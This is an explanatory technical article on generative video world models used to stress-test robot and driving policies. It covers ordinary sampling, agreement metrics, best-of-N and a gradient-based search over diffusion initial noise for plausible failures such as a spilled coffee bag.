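# Generative Video World Models for Adversarial Stress-Testing of Robot and Driving Policies

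## Policies, video world models and the futures they sample

A video world model is a learned model that takes recent camera images from a robot or car, along with a planned sequence of actions, and generates a video of what might happen if the machine carried those actions out. Engineers use these models to test control software without moving any hardware. The same images and actions can lead to several different futures, and a randomly sampled video will usually show a common one, so the software can look safer than it is. Adversarial stress-testing tries to correct for this by pushing the model toward futures that are bad but still plausible, and checking which actions allow them. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method of this kind for both driving and robot-arm models. One of its tasks, in which a robot moves an open bag of coffee beans, illustrates most of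 the problem.

### Policies

The software under test is a policy: the program that turns a robot's or vehicle's observations into actions. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the usual form for a robot as

$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad A_t = [a_t, \ldots, a_{t+H-1}], \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t].$$

Here $I_t$ is the current camera images, $\ell_t$ is an instruction in words, and $q_t$ is the robot's own state, such as its joint angles. The output $A_t$ is a chunk of $H$ future actions. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, takes new images and runs the policy again. A driving policy has much the same form, but typically outputs a planned path.

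A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built on a vision-language model (VLM), which takes in images or video and answers questions about them in text. Developers take a VLM already trained on web data and train it further to output robot actions, hoping that its web knowledge will carry over to physical control. It does to some extent, but Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

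Seo and colleagues' experiments use π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, as the VLA. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) explain in *π0.5* that such models usually learn by imitation. People demonstrate tasks, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to the demonstrated actions, given the camera images and the instruction. At run time, π0.5 first writes a subtask, such as picking up a plate, and then produces the chunk of actions for it. In the paper's tests, it cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data. More than a year after its release, it was still a common base for fine-tuning, according to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026). General-purpose language models can now also issue robot actions directly, although *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) notes that their reliability varies by task.

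### What a real trial costs

The obvious way to test a policy is to run it, but this is slow. In *ScaleEvals* (Sandhu, Sick and colleagues, 2026), one robot station completed 14.8 rollouts (single attempts at a task) an hour when people reset the scene and graded the results. Every 100 rollouts took four hours of active human work.

Those figures are tolerable for measuring an average success rate but much less so for finding a rare failure. If an arm spills coffee in one attempt out of fifty, a tester needs about 149 attempts, or roughly ten hours at that station, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one spill. The result then applies only to one kind of bag on one table. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) lists other factors that can vary, including camera viewpoint, the wording of the instruction, the starting positions of robot and objects,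 and the height of the table. Together they produce far more combinations than anyone can test.

Sandhu and colleagues automated more of the evaluation by having a VLM invent tasks from whatever state the scene was in and grade the videos afterwards. This raised the rate to 23.0 rollouts an hour and cut the human work to five minutes per 100 rollouts. But the robot still has to move, so they put acrylic barriers around the objects and limited its speed and force. *RoboWorld* (2026) lists safety and human oversight, along with hardware and physical access, among the constraints that remain on real-world evaluation. Spilled beans do little harm, but a car policy's collisions can injure people, and nobody can stage a few hundred of them on a public road to learn how often they happen.

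The traditional substitute is a physics simulator, in which engineers build the scene by hand and a program computes the motion from approximate physical laws. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Video World Models*, point out that the approximations are worst for soft, deformable objects. An open bag full of loose beans is close to a worst case. A video world model doesn't need a hand-built scene because it learns from footage how bags fold and beans pour, or at least how these motions look. But Mei and colleagues also describe generated videos in which objects appear, vanish or deform in ways that violate physics. Sandhu and colleagues regard both simulators and world models as useful proxies, and keep physical trials as the direct measure.

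### What goes in and what comes out

In Seo and colleagues' notation, a world model $f_\theta$ with learned parameters $\theta$ works like this:

$$\mathbf{o} \sim f_\theta(\,\cdot \mid \mathbf{o}^{\text{hist}}, \mathbf{a}).$$

The inputs are $\mathbf{o}^{\text{hist}}$, a short history of observations, and $\mathbf{a}$, the sequence of actions the robot or car will take. The output $\mathbf{o}$ is a stretch of future observations, mostly video. The symbol $\sim$ means that $\mathbf{o}$ is one draw from a distribution of possible futures, so a second draw with identical inputs may be different. Each such video is called an imagined rollout.

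A world model takes actions as input, unlike an ordinary video generator, which takes a picture and perhaps a line of text. Without the action input, a generator can show a robot arm handling a coffee bag, but not what would result from a particular movement of that arm.

Two world models recur in this line of work. Vista, by Gao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Vista*, generates the view through a car's front camera. Ctrl-World, by Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Ctrl-World*, generates the three camera views around a robot arm at a table. Both started from Stable Video Diffusion, an existing program that turns a still image into a short video, and both teams then trained it further on footage from their own domain. Seo and colleagues ran them with these settings:

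| | Vista | Ctrl-World |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | one, facing forward | two beside the table, one on the robot's wrist |
| Frame size in pixels | 576 × 1024 | 192 × 320 |
| One generated segment | 25 frames at 10 Hz (2.5 seconds) | 5 frames per camera at 5 Hz (1 second) |
| Action input | four future waypoints of the car | joint positions and gripper commands |

Gao and colleagues trained Vista on about 1,740 hours of driving video. The model can take up to three past frames as its history, because three consecutive frames are enough to work out each object's position, velocity and acceleration. For longer predictions, the last three frames of one clip become the history for the next, which allowed them to extend their videos to 15 seconds. Most of the training footage had no record of the driver's actions, so they used a separate, annotated dataset to teach the model to follow actions.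 An action can be a path, a steering angle with a speed, a goal point or a plain command such as turning left.

Ctrl-World was trained on DROID, a collection of robot recordings from 13 institutions that all used the same equipment: a Franka Panda arm, two outside cameras and one wrist camera (*DROID*, 2024). The wrist view helps because the point of contact is often hidden from outside. Guo and colleagues found that models with a single outside view therefore tend to show objects jumping into the gripper before anything touches them. Ctrl-World also receives seven earlier frames, spaced a second or two apart and each tagged with the arm's position, so it can draw on an earlier frame with a similar pose when generating a new one. When segments are chained end to end, the videos stay coherent for more than 20 seconds.

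About 19,000 of the 95,599 recordings in DROID are failed attempts, which are useful for generating failures, though Guo and colleagues caution that many ways of failing still lie outside the data. They also found the model imprecise about collisions, sliding objects and rotations, and manipulation tasks tend to go wrong at just those moments. Seo and colleagues therefore trained both models further on footage that included crashes and failed robot tasks before any stress-testing.

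### From noise to video

Vista and Ctrl-World are diffusion models. Engineers train them by adding random noise to a great many real videos, at every strength from faint grain to complete static, and having a neural network estimate the noise. To generate a video, the program starts from pure static and repeatedly removes a little of the noise that the network estimates. Seo and colleagues use 50 such steps. At each step, the network also receives the observation history and the actions, which keeps the video consistent with the earlier scene and the planned movement.

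All of this happens on compressed frames, because working on the pixels themselves would take far too much computation. An encoder first turns each frame into a small grid of numbers, called its latent representation, and a decoder turns the finished grid back into a picture. In Stable Video Diffusion, the grid has one eighth of the frame's height and width, with four numbers at each position. A Vista frame therefore shrinks from about 1.8 million colour values to 4 × 72 × 128 = 36,864 numbers, and a full 25-frame clip comes to 921,600. A Ctrl-World segment, with five frames from each of three cameras, comes to 57,600.

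One Vista clip starts from 921,600 random numbers, one for each value in the compressed video. These numbers are called the initial noise. If the sampler adds no more randomness, as in Seo and colleagues' set-up, the initial noise determines everything that the history and the actions leave open, so the same history, actions and noise always produce the same video.

### Why one action sequence has several futures

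In the coffee-bag task, an open bag of coffee beans stands on a table next to a container, and the robot has to put the bag into the container without spilling any beans. The amount of coffee varies from trial to trial, and the cameras show only part of it. If the gripper drops the bag from high above the table, the beans may stay in or scatter, and the images don't contain enough information to predict which. If the gripper lowers the bag until it almost touches down before releasing it, a spill is unlikely and may not appear in any of the futures the model can generate. A policy that drops the bag and one that sets it down could both finish a given trial without a spill, so distinguishing them requires comparing the range of possible outcomes for each.

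This spread comes partly from hidden contents and partly from contact. A bag that lands on its edge may settle upright or tip over, depending on differences too small for a camera to resolve. On the road, the main source is other people. After the same manoeuvre by the test car, the driver behind may brake or hold speed, and the car's cameras cannot show in advance which the driver will do.

A world model can generate different futures from the same images even if the physics is deterministic, because the images leave some things undetermined. Some of the spread may also come from the model rather than the world. Gao and colleagues run Vista several times on the same frames and action with different noise, and count strong disagreement between the runs against the action. They reason that unfamiliar inputs make a generator's output more varied. A wide range of generated futures can therefore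 mean that the situation is risky or that the model has learned it poorly, and the videos alone are not enough to tell which. For the same reason, a "plausible" future in this field is only one that the world model's learned distribution supports, and it may be unlikely or violate physics.

### Sampling, steering and the loop

Nominal sampling means drawing the initial noise at random and accepting whatever video results. Most work that tests policies in world models does this, and how well the resulting success rates agree with real robots is a separate question. Steering means influencing a trained generator at the time of use, without retraining it, to produce a target event. The target event is the outcome the tester is looking for, such as beans on the table or a collision. Seo and colleagues steer by searching for initial noise that leads to the target event.

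The action sequence can enter such a test in two ways. In closed loop, the policy and the world model take turns. The policy receives the current images and outputs a chunk of actions, the world model generates the next second or so of video, and the last frames go back to the policy, which outputs the next chunk. Guo and colleagues built Ctrl-World for exactly this exchange. In open loop, the tester fixes the whole action sequence in advance and the policy has no chance to respond. (Driving researchers also use the term for a slightly different arrangement. In the open-loop tests that *OpenLongTail* (2026) describes, the fixed part is the recorded camera footage, which stays the same whatever the policy outputs.)

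Seo and colleagues work in open loop. They take action sequences that a policy could have produced and ask what might follow from each, and they state that they do not evaluate a complete policy in closed loop. A steered failure is therefore evidence about the actions rather than the policy. If the generated bag starts to tip, a policy that received those frames might straighten it, whereas a fixed sequence continues and the bag spills. Closed-loop evaluation would test the policy itself, but it would require repeatedly feeding the policy generated images, and the world model's errors can compound as the rollout gets longer.

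"Adversarial" can also describe attacks on the world model, which are easily confused with stress tests of the policy. An attacker can tamper with the model's inputs, for instance by altering the camera images slightly so that the predicted video is wrong. A successful attack exposes a weakness in the world model and is not evidence against the policy. A stress test leaves the camera images and actions unchanged and varies only the noise, which the model would otherwise draw at random. As long as the chosen noise resembles an ordinary random draw, nominal sampling could have produced the spill in the video with enough tries, so the spill is evidence against the action that led to it. If the search selects noise that no random draw would ever produce, the tester is attacking the world model instead of testing the policy.

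## Evaluating a policy by ordinary sampling, and what it misses

To evaluate a policy by nominal sampling, a team runs it many times in generated video and counts the successes. Several teams have compared these success rates with those of real robots and found good agreement, in one case a correlation of 0.989. This agreement is useful for choosing the best of eight policies, but it is much weaker evidence about whether any of them will fail one time in fifty.

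### One imagined trial

An imagined trial starts from a real image. Guo and colleagues use one from recorded data or photograph the table in front of the robot, so that real and imagined trials can begin with the same arrangement of objects. The policy's actions often need converting before the world model can use them. The policies Guo and colleagues tested output joint velocities, but their version of Ctrl-World takes gripper positions. They therefore use a small network to predict the joint angles that the velocities would produce, then calculate the gripper position from those angles and the arm's geometry. The policy and the world model then take turns in a closed loop, for 20 rounds in the paper's example rollouts.

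A physics simulator stores the position of every object and can check automatically whether a bag is in a container. A video world model outputs only video, so a person or another model has to watch it and judge the result. Guo and colleagues had people do this using written criteria. For instance, a towel counts as folded if its surface area ends up halved. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) used GPT-4o, a vision-language model (VLM) from OpenAI, and gave it a few frames and a description of the task. They later renamed their system WorldGym. Its current protocol takes the majority of five separate VLM verdicts on each rollout, as *World-Gymnast* (2026) describes.

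*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), which repeats WorldGym's robot tasks with other world models, reports that the released code gives the judge only frames 0, 20 and 40 of a 40-step rollout. Three frames are enough to show beans lying on a table at the end, but probably not to show a gripper knocking a cup that then settles back.

The policy's estimated success rate is the average verdict over $N$ rollouts:

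$$\hat{\rho}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{R}\big(\mathbf{o}^{(i)}, g\big).$$

Here $\mathbf{o}^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th imagined rollout, $g$ is the task, and $\hat{R}$ is 1 if the judge labels the rollout a success and 0 otherwise. The estimate has a standard error of $\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)/N}$, where $\rho$ is the success rate over infinitely many imagined rollouts. For a policy that succeeds half the time, 20 rollouts give a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so they can't reliably distinguish a 50 per cent policy from a 60 per cent one.

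### Measuring agreement with real robots

To find out whether such estimates mean anything, researchers run the same policies on a real robot and compare. Let $R_i$ be the real success rate of policy $i$ and $S_i$ its imagined one. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)(S_i-\bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}}.$$

The Pearson correlation equals 1 when the points lie on any rising straight line, so a world model that halves every success rate still scores 1. Many papers add the Spearman correlation, which applies the same formula to the policies' ranks.

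Roboticists devised another measure, the mean maximum rank violation, for physics simulators. It penalises the world model for putting two policies in the wrong order, in proportion to how different they really are:

$$V_{ij} = |R_i - R_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(S_i < S_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\big], \qquad \text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j} V_{ij}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the imagined order contradicts the real one and 0 otherwise. Each of the $n$ policies contributes its worst violation, and lower is better. Suppose three policies really succeed 80, 75 and 30 per cent of the time. If the world model swaps the first two, each contributes 0.05, and the result is 0.10/3, or about 0.03. If it swaps the last two, each contributes 0.45, and the result is 0.30. Swapping two policies with similar success rates barely raises the result, which is sensible for someone who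 only wants a good policy. As with the correlations, a world model can get a perfect result on this measure even if all its success rates are wrong.

### Results from five systems

Quevedo and colleagues first compared their world model with LIBERO, a physics simulator in which true success rates are easy to measure. They ran OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, 32 times on each of four groups of tasks. Its true success rates were 91, 72, 56 and 47 per cent, while the world model's estimates were 69, 56, 28 and 16 per cent. The estimates were all too low but in the right order. When they added random jitter to the policy's actions until it almost always failed, the estimates became too high. At the mildest level of jitter, the policy succeeded 9 per cent of the time in LIBERO and 50 per cent in the world model. The estimates still put the three jitter levels in the right order. For real robots,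 the 2026 conference version, *WorldGym*, gives a Pearson correlation of 0.78 between imagined and real success rates.

Guo and colleagues ran three policies from Physical Intelligence on seven tasks, both on their own robot and in Ctrl-World. They recorded whether the robot attempted what the instruction asked for, and separately whether it succeeded. Averaged over the seven tasks, their published rates come to:

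| Policy | Followed instruction, real | Followed instruction, imagined | Succeeded, real | Succeeded, imagined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 37% | 25% | 34% | 19% |
| π0-FAST | 52% | 42% | 48% | 29% |
| π0.5 | 82% | 69% | 76% | 49% |

The ranking is correct, and the Pearson correlation across the three pairs of average success rates is above 0.99, although the imagined rates are only about 60 per cent of the real ones. When the tasks are treated separately, giving 21 pairs, the correlation falls to about 0.83. Much of the scatter comes from a couple of tasks, such as closing a laptop, where π0.5 succeeded in 70 per cent of real trials and 5 per cent of imagined ones. Guo and colleagues attribute the low imagined success rates to contact physics that the model renders imprecisely. They also noticed that policies in real trials often keep trying after a failed grasp, which the generated video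 sometimes fails to reproduce.

Much smaller models can do this too. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, train a separate world model for each task on about 600 recorded episodes, which one person can collect in six hours. The model runs at 15 frames a second on a single consumer graphics card. They tested four types of policy, including partly trained versions of each, on four tasks from 20 starting arrangements. They used graded scores, such as the number of clips a rope passes through, rather than plain success or failure. The correlation between scores in the world model and on the real robot was about 0.85 on two tasks, 0.89 on another and 0.99 on the last. On three of the tasks, scores in the world model were slightly higher than real ones, the opposite of what Guo and colleagues found. All 20 arrangements came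 from the range of scenes in the model's training data, so the result covers only familiar conditions.

In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues compared results from their world model with the leaderboard of RoboArena, a large benchmark of policies on real robots with the same equipment as DROID. They ran eight policies in the model for 30 seconds from each usable RoboArena starting picture. The 4,186 rollouts, roughly 520 per policy, took about 100 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip. The Pearson correlation with the leaderboard was 0.989 and the Spearman correlation was 0.970, but agreement was worse with fewer trials. Runway's *Accelerating robot policy evaluation* describes a similar test of the video company's own world model, also with eight policies and RoboArena tasks, but with about ten people grading each of 1,450 rollouts. The correlation was 0.95.

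Google DeepMind has also evaluated its Gemini Robotics policies in a world model built on its Veo video generator, so the practice has spread beyond academic labs.

Ranking these systems by their correlations would be a mistake. With only eight policies, a standard 95 per cent interval around Runway's 0.95 runs from about 0.74 to 0.99, and RoboWorld's figure falls inside it. The unit of comparison also varies. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* pools 51 combinations of policy and task, which is a harder test than correlating a few averages, as the Ctrl-World numbers show. The choice of policies matters too, because a mixture of very good and very bad ones produces a high correlation almost automatically. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, notes that a world model tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new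 states or exploits a flaw in the generated video. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) attempts to study reliability more systematically, with seven world models, eight tasks and more than 324,000 rollouts. In those experiments, reliability depended on the model's training data, action representation and memory, among other things.

### A lenient judge

RoboWorld's correlation depends partly on its scoring scheme. GPT-4o scores each rollout from 0 to 5, with partial credit for reaching and touching the right object. The scale has separate levels for rollouts in which the generated video breaks down, for example because the object dissolves when the gripper touches it. These levels keep the world model's mistakes from counting against the policy. When rollouts were scored only as success or failure, the Spearman correlation fell from 0.970 to 0.922.

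Even so, GPT-4o was lenient in *RoboWorld*, where a manual check of about 100 rollouts found its average score about one point higher than the human average. It sometimes awarded success or near-success when the scene had hardly changed. Quevedo and colleagues had found GPT-4o to be strict, if anything. In one set of real robot videos, it recognised 81 per cent of the successes and very rarely passed a failure. Generated videos and a different scoring scale may explain the difference, though neither team tested this.

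If a lenient judge adds one point to every policy's average score, the Pearson correlation and the ranking of the policies stay the same. But a tester looking for failures will miss some of the videos that show them, because the judge scores those videos too high.

The scoring rule also makes the test poor at detecting accidents. The team splits each 30-second rollout into two halves, scores them separately and keeps the higher score. If the first half counts as a success, they skip the second to save money. A robot that puts the coffee bag neatly into the container and then knocks it over on the way out could therefore keep full marks. This is a reasonable way to save money when the test is only meant to show whether a policy can do the task.

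### Why a good average can hide a rare failure

Suppose that a policy drops the coffee bag from a height, and that the beans spill in 2 per cent of the futures that the world model generates from a given picture and action sequence. If each future has probability $p$ of containing the spill, the chance that $N$ independent samples contain at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

With $p = 0.02$ and $N = 20$, this probability is about 33 per cent, so two times out of three the tester sees 20 clean videos and a perfect score. A 95 per cent chance of seeing a spill takes 149 samples, the same number as on a real robot, so the world model only makes each attempt cheaper and safer.

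It may not be all that cheap. Seo and colleagues put the running time of current world models at several minutes per imagined rollout. Even at one or two minutes per Vista video, the totals for a single picture and a single action sequence would be:

| Chance of the event in one sample | Chance of seeing it in 20 samples | Samples for a 95% chance | Time at 1–2 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 29 | 0.5–1 hour |
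| 2% | 33% | 149 | 2.5–5 hours |
| 1% | 18% | 299 | 5–10 hours |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 | 50–100 hours |

For probabilities this small, the required number of samples is roughly $3/p$. Because the samples are independent, a tester with 149 machines could run them all at once and finish in a minute or two, but the total computation would be the same. Faster world models reduce that total, while comparing ten candidate actions multiplies it by ten.

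Clean results are also weaker evidence than they look. After 20 rollouts without a spill, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the spill rate is still 14 per cent. After 149 clean rollouts, it is 2 per cent. These limits apply to the rate inside the world model, and the real rate could be quite different.

Thousands of rollouts, like RoboWorld's, are enough to find some failures. If a policy has a 2 per cent chance of failing wherever it starts, even a few hundred rollouts from different pictures will almost certainly include a failure. But dangerous failures tend to cluster in particular situations. WorldGym's robot test uses 17 tasks with ten starting pictures each, and runs one rollout from each picture. Those 170 rollouts per policy have about a 97 per cent chance of including a failure that happens 2 per cent of the time from every picture. If the failure can happen from only one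 picture, and happens there 2 per cent of the time, the chance of finding it is just 2 per cent, because the test runs only one rollout from that picture.

None of this would show up in the agreement measures. Eight policies might have real success rates ranging from 20 to 90 per cent and spill rates of at most 2 per cent. If a world model were accurate except that it never generated a spill, its success rates would be wrong by at most two points, while the policies differ by up to seventy. The Pearson correlation would therefore stay above 0.99. The rank violation would also be negligible, because it weights each mistake by the real difference between the policies. A world model that cannot generate a spill could therefore have a correlation as high as RoboWorld's.

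### Best-of-N sampling

The simplest way to look for bad outcomes is best-of-$N$ sampling. The tester holds the starting picture and the actions fixed, draws $N$ rollouts with different noise, scores each for the target event and keeps the highest-scoring one. Seo and colleagues use this as the baseline for their steering method and give both the same computing budget.

Best-of-N improves on averaging. A single spill among 20 rollouts lowers the success rate by five points, which is easy to dismiss as noise, but best-of-N ranks that rollout first. Even when nothing spills, a graded score lets the tester see the rollout in which the bag tilted furthest. Since every rollout is an ordinary random draw, the top-ranked video is as plausible as any other sample.

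But best-of-N selection can't find a spill in a batch that doesn't contain one. The chance of finding one is still $1-(1-p)^N$, so at $p = 0.02$ and $N = 20$, a batch contains no spill about two times out of three. The draws are also independent, so when the bag nearly tips over in one rollout, best-of-N doesn't try small variations on that near miss, as a person searching by hand would.

Best-of-N also requires a more accurate judge. Suppose that a VLM wrongly reports a spill in 5 per cent of harmless videos. That is a modest error in an average over many rollouts. But across 20 harmless videos, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent, and best-of-N would select a video with a false alarm. More samples raise this chance, so somebody has to watch the selected video before drawing any conclusion from it.

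If the world model assigns the event zero probability, best-of-N will not find it, however many samples it draws. The same limit applies to every search that stays within the model's distribution, including steering.

### What ordinary sampling does better

Nominal sampling estimates how often events happen, which a search for the worst case doesn't do. If 3 of 150 random rollouts end in a spill, the best estimate of the spill rate in the world model is 2 per cent, and standard methods can put error bars on it. If a search finds a spill after ten guided attempts, the rate can't be estimated this way, because the search chose the noise to produce a spill. The result shows only that the model can generate a spill, whose probability could be one in fifty or one in a million.

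The same difficulty arises in ranking policies. Suppose one policy spills in 2 per cent of rollouts and another in half of them. A warehouse might accept the first rate but not the second, yet a good enough search will find a spill for both policies and make them look equally bad. Twenty ordinary rollouts of each will almost certainly separate them, with about ten spills for one policy and usually none for the other. Ordinary sampling is therefore the right tool for choosing between versions of a policy during development, which is the use Wang and colleagues have in mind, and the evidence that it works on familiar tasks is fairly strong.

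## Searching the initial noise for a bad outcome

Random sampling shows how often an action sequence goes wrong. Seo and colleagues instead search for the worst outcome the sequence could plausibly lead to. They generate one video, score how close it comes to the target event, adjust the initial noise slightly to raise the score, and repeat. On Vista, 20 rounds take about half an hour.

### The worst outcome an action allows

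Seo and colleagues write the problem as a choice of actions:

$$\mathbf{a}^* = \arg\min_{\mathbf{a}\in\mathcal{A}}\ \max_{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}\in\mathbb{R}^D}\ C\big(f_\theta(\boldsymbol{\epsilon}, \mathbf{o}^{\text{hist}}, \mathbf{a})\big).$$

In the formula, the initial noise $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is a list of $D$ numbers, 921,600 for Vista and 57,600 for Ctrl-World. The world model $f_\theta$ turns that noise, the observation history $\mathbf{o}^{\text{hist}}$ and the action sequence $\mathbf{a}$ into a video. The criterion $C$ scores the video higher the more clearly the target event appears. The inner $\max$ finds the noise that produces the highest-scoring, and therefore worst, video for a given action sequence. The outer $\min$ picks the candidate sequence in the set $\mathcal{A}$ whose worst video is least bad.

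Suppose a positive score means a visible coffee spill. Dropping the bag might score −4 in a typical video and +5 in the worst one, while lowering it gently might score −3 and −1. A tester who looks only at typical videos would choose the drop because its score is lower. Under the min-max rule, the tester would instead choose the gentle placement, because its worst score is lower and even that video contains no spill. The rule doesn't account for how likely the worst videos are.

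As written, the inner maximum ranges over every possible list of $D$ numbers, including ones that no random draw would produce. Seo and colleagues therefore build $C$ from a VLM's score and a penalty on noise that stops looking random.

The outer step is fairly easy if the candidates form a short list, such as the few paths a planner proposes for a car. It can also be a whole training process, with $\mathcal{A}$ covering everything a policy might do. The inner step is hard in either case, because trying each noise vector requires generating a full video.

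*Robust Visuomotor Policy Learning in Uncertain World Models*, a Carnegie Mellon page on the same research, describes separate methods for two problems. The noise search deals with aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that remains no matter how well the model has learned. A detector for inputs unlike the training data deals with situations where the model's predictions are unreliable.

### How the noise selects the video

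The formula for a single denoising step shows why the initial noise alone selects the video once the history and actions are fixed. Let $\mathbf{x}^\tau$ be the compressed video at noise level $\tau$, which counts down from $T$ (pure static) to 0 (the finished video). A noisy training example is a mixture,

$$\mathbf{x}^\tau = \alpha^\tau \mathbf{x}^0 + \sigma^\tau \boldsymbol{\epsilon},$$

where $\alpha^\tau$ scales the clean video and $\sigma^\tau$ sets the strength of the noise. The network's estimate of the noise in $\mathbf{x}^\tau$, given the history and the actions, is $g^\tau$. One step of generation is then

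$$\mathbf{x}^{\tau-1} = \alpha^{\tau-1}\left(\frac{\mathbf{x}^\tau - \sigma^\tau g^\tau}{\alpha^\tau}\right) + \sigma^{\tau-1} g^\tau.$$

The expression in brackets removes all the estimated noise at once, giving an early guess at the finished video. The last term adds the same estimated noise back at a slightly lower strength. The network then makes a better estimate from the slightly cleaner result, and so on for 50 steps.

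This formula has no random terms, so the only randomness comes from the initial noise $\mathbf{x}^T = \boldsymbol{\epsilon}$, and the whole procedure is a deterministic function, $\mathbf{o} = f_\theta(\boldsymbol{\epsilon}, \mathbf{o}^{\text{hist}}, \mathbf{a})$. Some other samplers add fresh noise at every step, so their output also depends on those later draws.

Changing any of Vista's 921,600 noise numbers therefore changes the video, but a tester can't look up which ones make a bag tip over. A gradient supplies that information as a list of 921,600 slopes, each showing how much the score would change if one noise number increased slightly.

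### Noise search in image generation

People first searched the noise to get better pictures, because a text-to-image model can draw a poor picture from one noise sample and a good one from another. In *ReNO*, Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024) credit a method called DOODL with starting this line of work. DOODL took about ten minutes per image and a later method, D-Flow, took about 40, because both work with generators that take many denoising steps.

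Their own solution was to use distilled generators, in which a second network is trained to do in one step, or a few, what the original does in dozens. With only one step to differentiate through, up to 50 rounds of search took 20 to 50 seconds. In one demonstration, the score rewarded a single colour. The car in the picture changed colour first, then the background, and about ten rounds were enough.

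In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) kept the many-step generator. They saved memory with gradient checkpointing, which discards intermediate results and recalculates them when computing the gradient. Their method can also adjust the noise that some samplers add at each generation step. They proved that, if the score changes smoothly with the noise and the optimization steps are small enough, each optimization step raises the average score over random starting points until the gradients reach zero. For scores without a usable gradient, they estimated one from the score's values.

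Noise search is harder for video. Pu and Kong (2026) explain in *NoisEasier* that it remained largely unexplored for text-to-video models because the denoising chains are long, memory use is high and the available video scores are easy to game. They used generators distilled to four steps and ran 25 rounds of search. On prompts that called for several objects, one generator's benchmark score rose from 54 to 79 per cent. Their samplers inject new noise between steps, and adjusting this noise along with the initial noise raised the score faster than adjusting the initial noise alone. With Seo and colleagues' sampler, Vista and Ctrl-World add no noise after the start and take 50 steps instead of four, so the gradient had to be handled differently.

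### The search, step by step

For a fixed history and action sequence, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw the initial noise at random, exactly as in nominal sampling.
2. Generate the video.
3. Score it with the VLM, and keep the video if its score is the highest so far.
4. Estimate the gradient of the score with respect to the noise, and add the gradient of the penalty that keeps the noise looking random.
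5. Clip the result. Limit each of its $D$ entries to between −0.3 and 0.3, then shrink the whole vector to length 1 if it is longer than that.
6. Add the clipped vector to the noise. If the length of the new noise vector differs from $\sqrt{D}$ by more than 3, rescale it to exactly $\sqrt{D}$, the typical length of a random draw (960 for Vista, 240 for Ctrl-World).
7. Return to step 2, for 20 rounds on Vista or 10 on Ctrl-World.

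The search returns the highest-scoring video from any round, not just the last. Because the first round is an ordinary random sample, the final score cannot be lower than that of the nominal video the search started from.

Most machine learning optimisers use momentum, so each step carries over part of the previous ones. Seo and colleagues leave it out because the accumulated steps can easily push the noise outside the range of ordinary draws.

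### A shortcut around 50 denoising steps

Step 4 is the difficult one. In principle the gradient is a routine calculation, since every operation between the noise and the score is differentiable. Writing $d^\tau$ for one denoising step, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}} C = \left[\frac{\partial d^1}{\partial \mathbf{x}^1}\,\frac{\partial d^2}{\partial \mathbf{x}^2}\cdots\frac{\partial d^{T}}{\partial \mathbf{x}^{T}}\right]^{\top} \nabla_{\mathbf{x}^0} C.$$

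Each factor in the brackets is a Jacobian, a matrix that records how each output of a step depends on each input. For Vista, one such matrix would have about 850 billion entries. Software never builds the full matrix, but it needs the network's internal results from all 50 steps. Seo and colleagues found this impractical for Vista on an H100 with 80 GB of memory, even with gradient checkpointing.

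In *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), which trains video generators, peak memory rose from 56 GB to 75 GB when the gradient ran back through the last four denoising steps instead of only the last one. Most of the benefit came from those few steps, so stopping there was a sensible compromise. This works for training because every step uses the network's weights, which are what training adjusts. A noise search adjusts the initial noise, which enters only at the first step, so its gradient has to run back through all the steps.

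Seo and colleagues take their shortcut from Ahn, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *A Noise is Worth Diffusion Guidance*. Differentiating the sampler formula gives the Jacobian of one step:

$$\frac{\partial d^\tau}{\partial \mathbf{x}^\tau} = r^\tau \mathbf{I} + \left(\sigma^{\tau-1} - r^\tau \sigma^\tau\right)\mathbf{J}^\tau, \qquad r^\tau = \frac{\alpha^{\tau-1}}{\alpha^\tau}.$$

Here $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{J}^\tau$ is the Jacobian of the network's noise estimate. The expensive part is $\mathbf{J}^\tau$. Now assume that it is roughly a multiple of the identity, $\mathbf{J}^\tau \approx \rho^\tau \mathbf{I}$. In other words, each number in the noise estimate depends only on the number at the same position in the input, and equally strongly at every position. Every factor in the chain is then a plain number times $\mathbf{I}$, and so is their product:

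$$\nabla_{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}} C \approx \beta\, \nabla_{\mathbf{x}^0} C, \qquad \beta = \prod_{\tau=1}^{T}\left[r^\tau + \left(\sigma^{\tau-1} - r^\tau\sigma^\tau\right)\rho^\tau\right].$$

The gradient calculation now goes back only to the finished compressed video, $\mathbf{x}^0$, and skips the 50 denoising steps. Because $\mathbf{x}^0$ has the same shape as the noise, the scaled gradient can be used directly in the update. Seo and colleagues tune $\beta$ by hand instead of computing it from the formula, setting it to 300 for Vista and 100 for Ctrl-World. Since clipping limits the step's length, $\beta$ mainly sets the weight of the VLM's score relative to the noise penalty.

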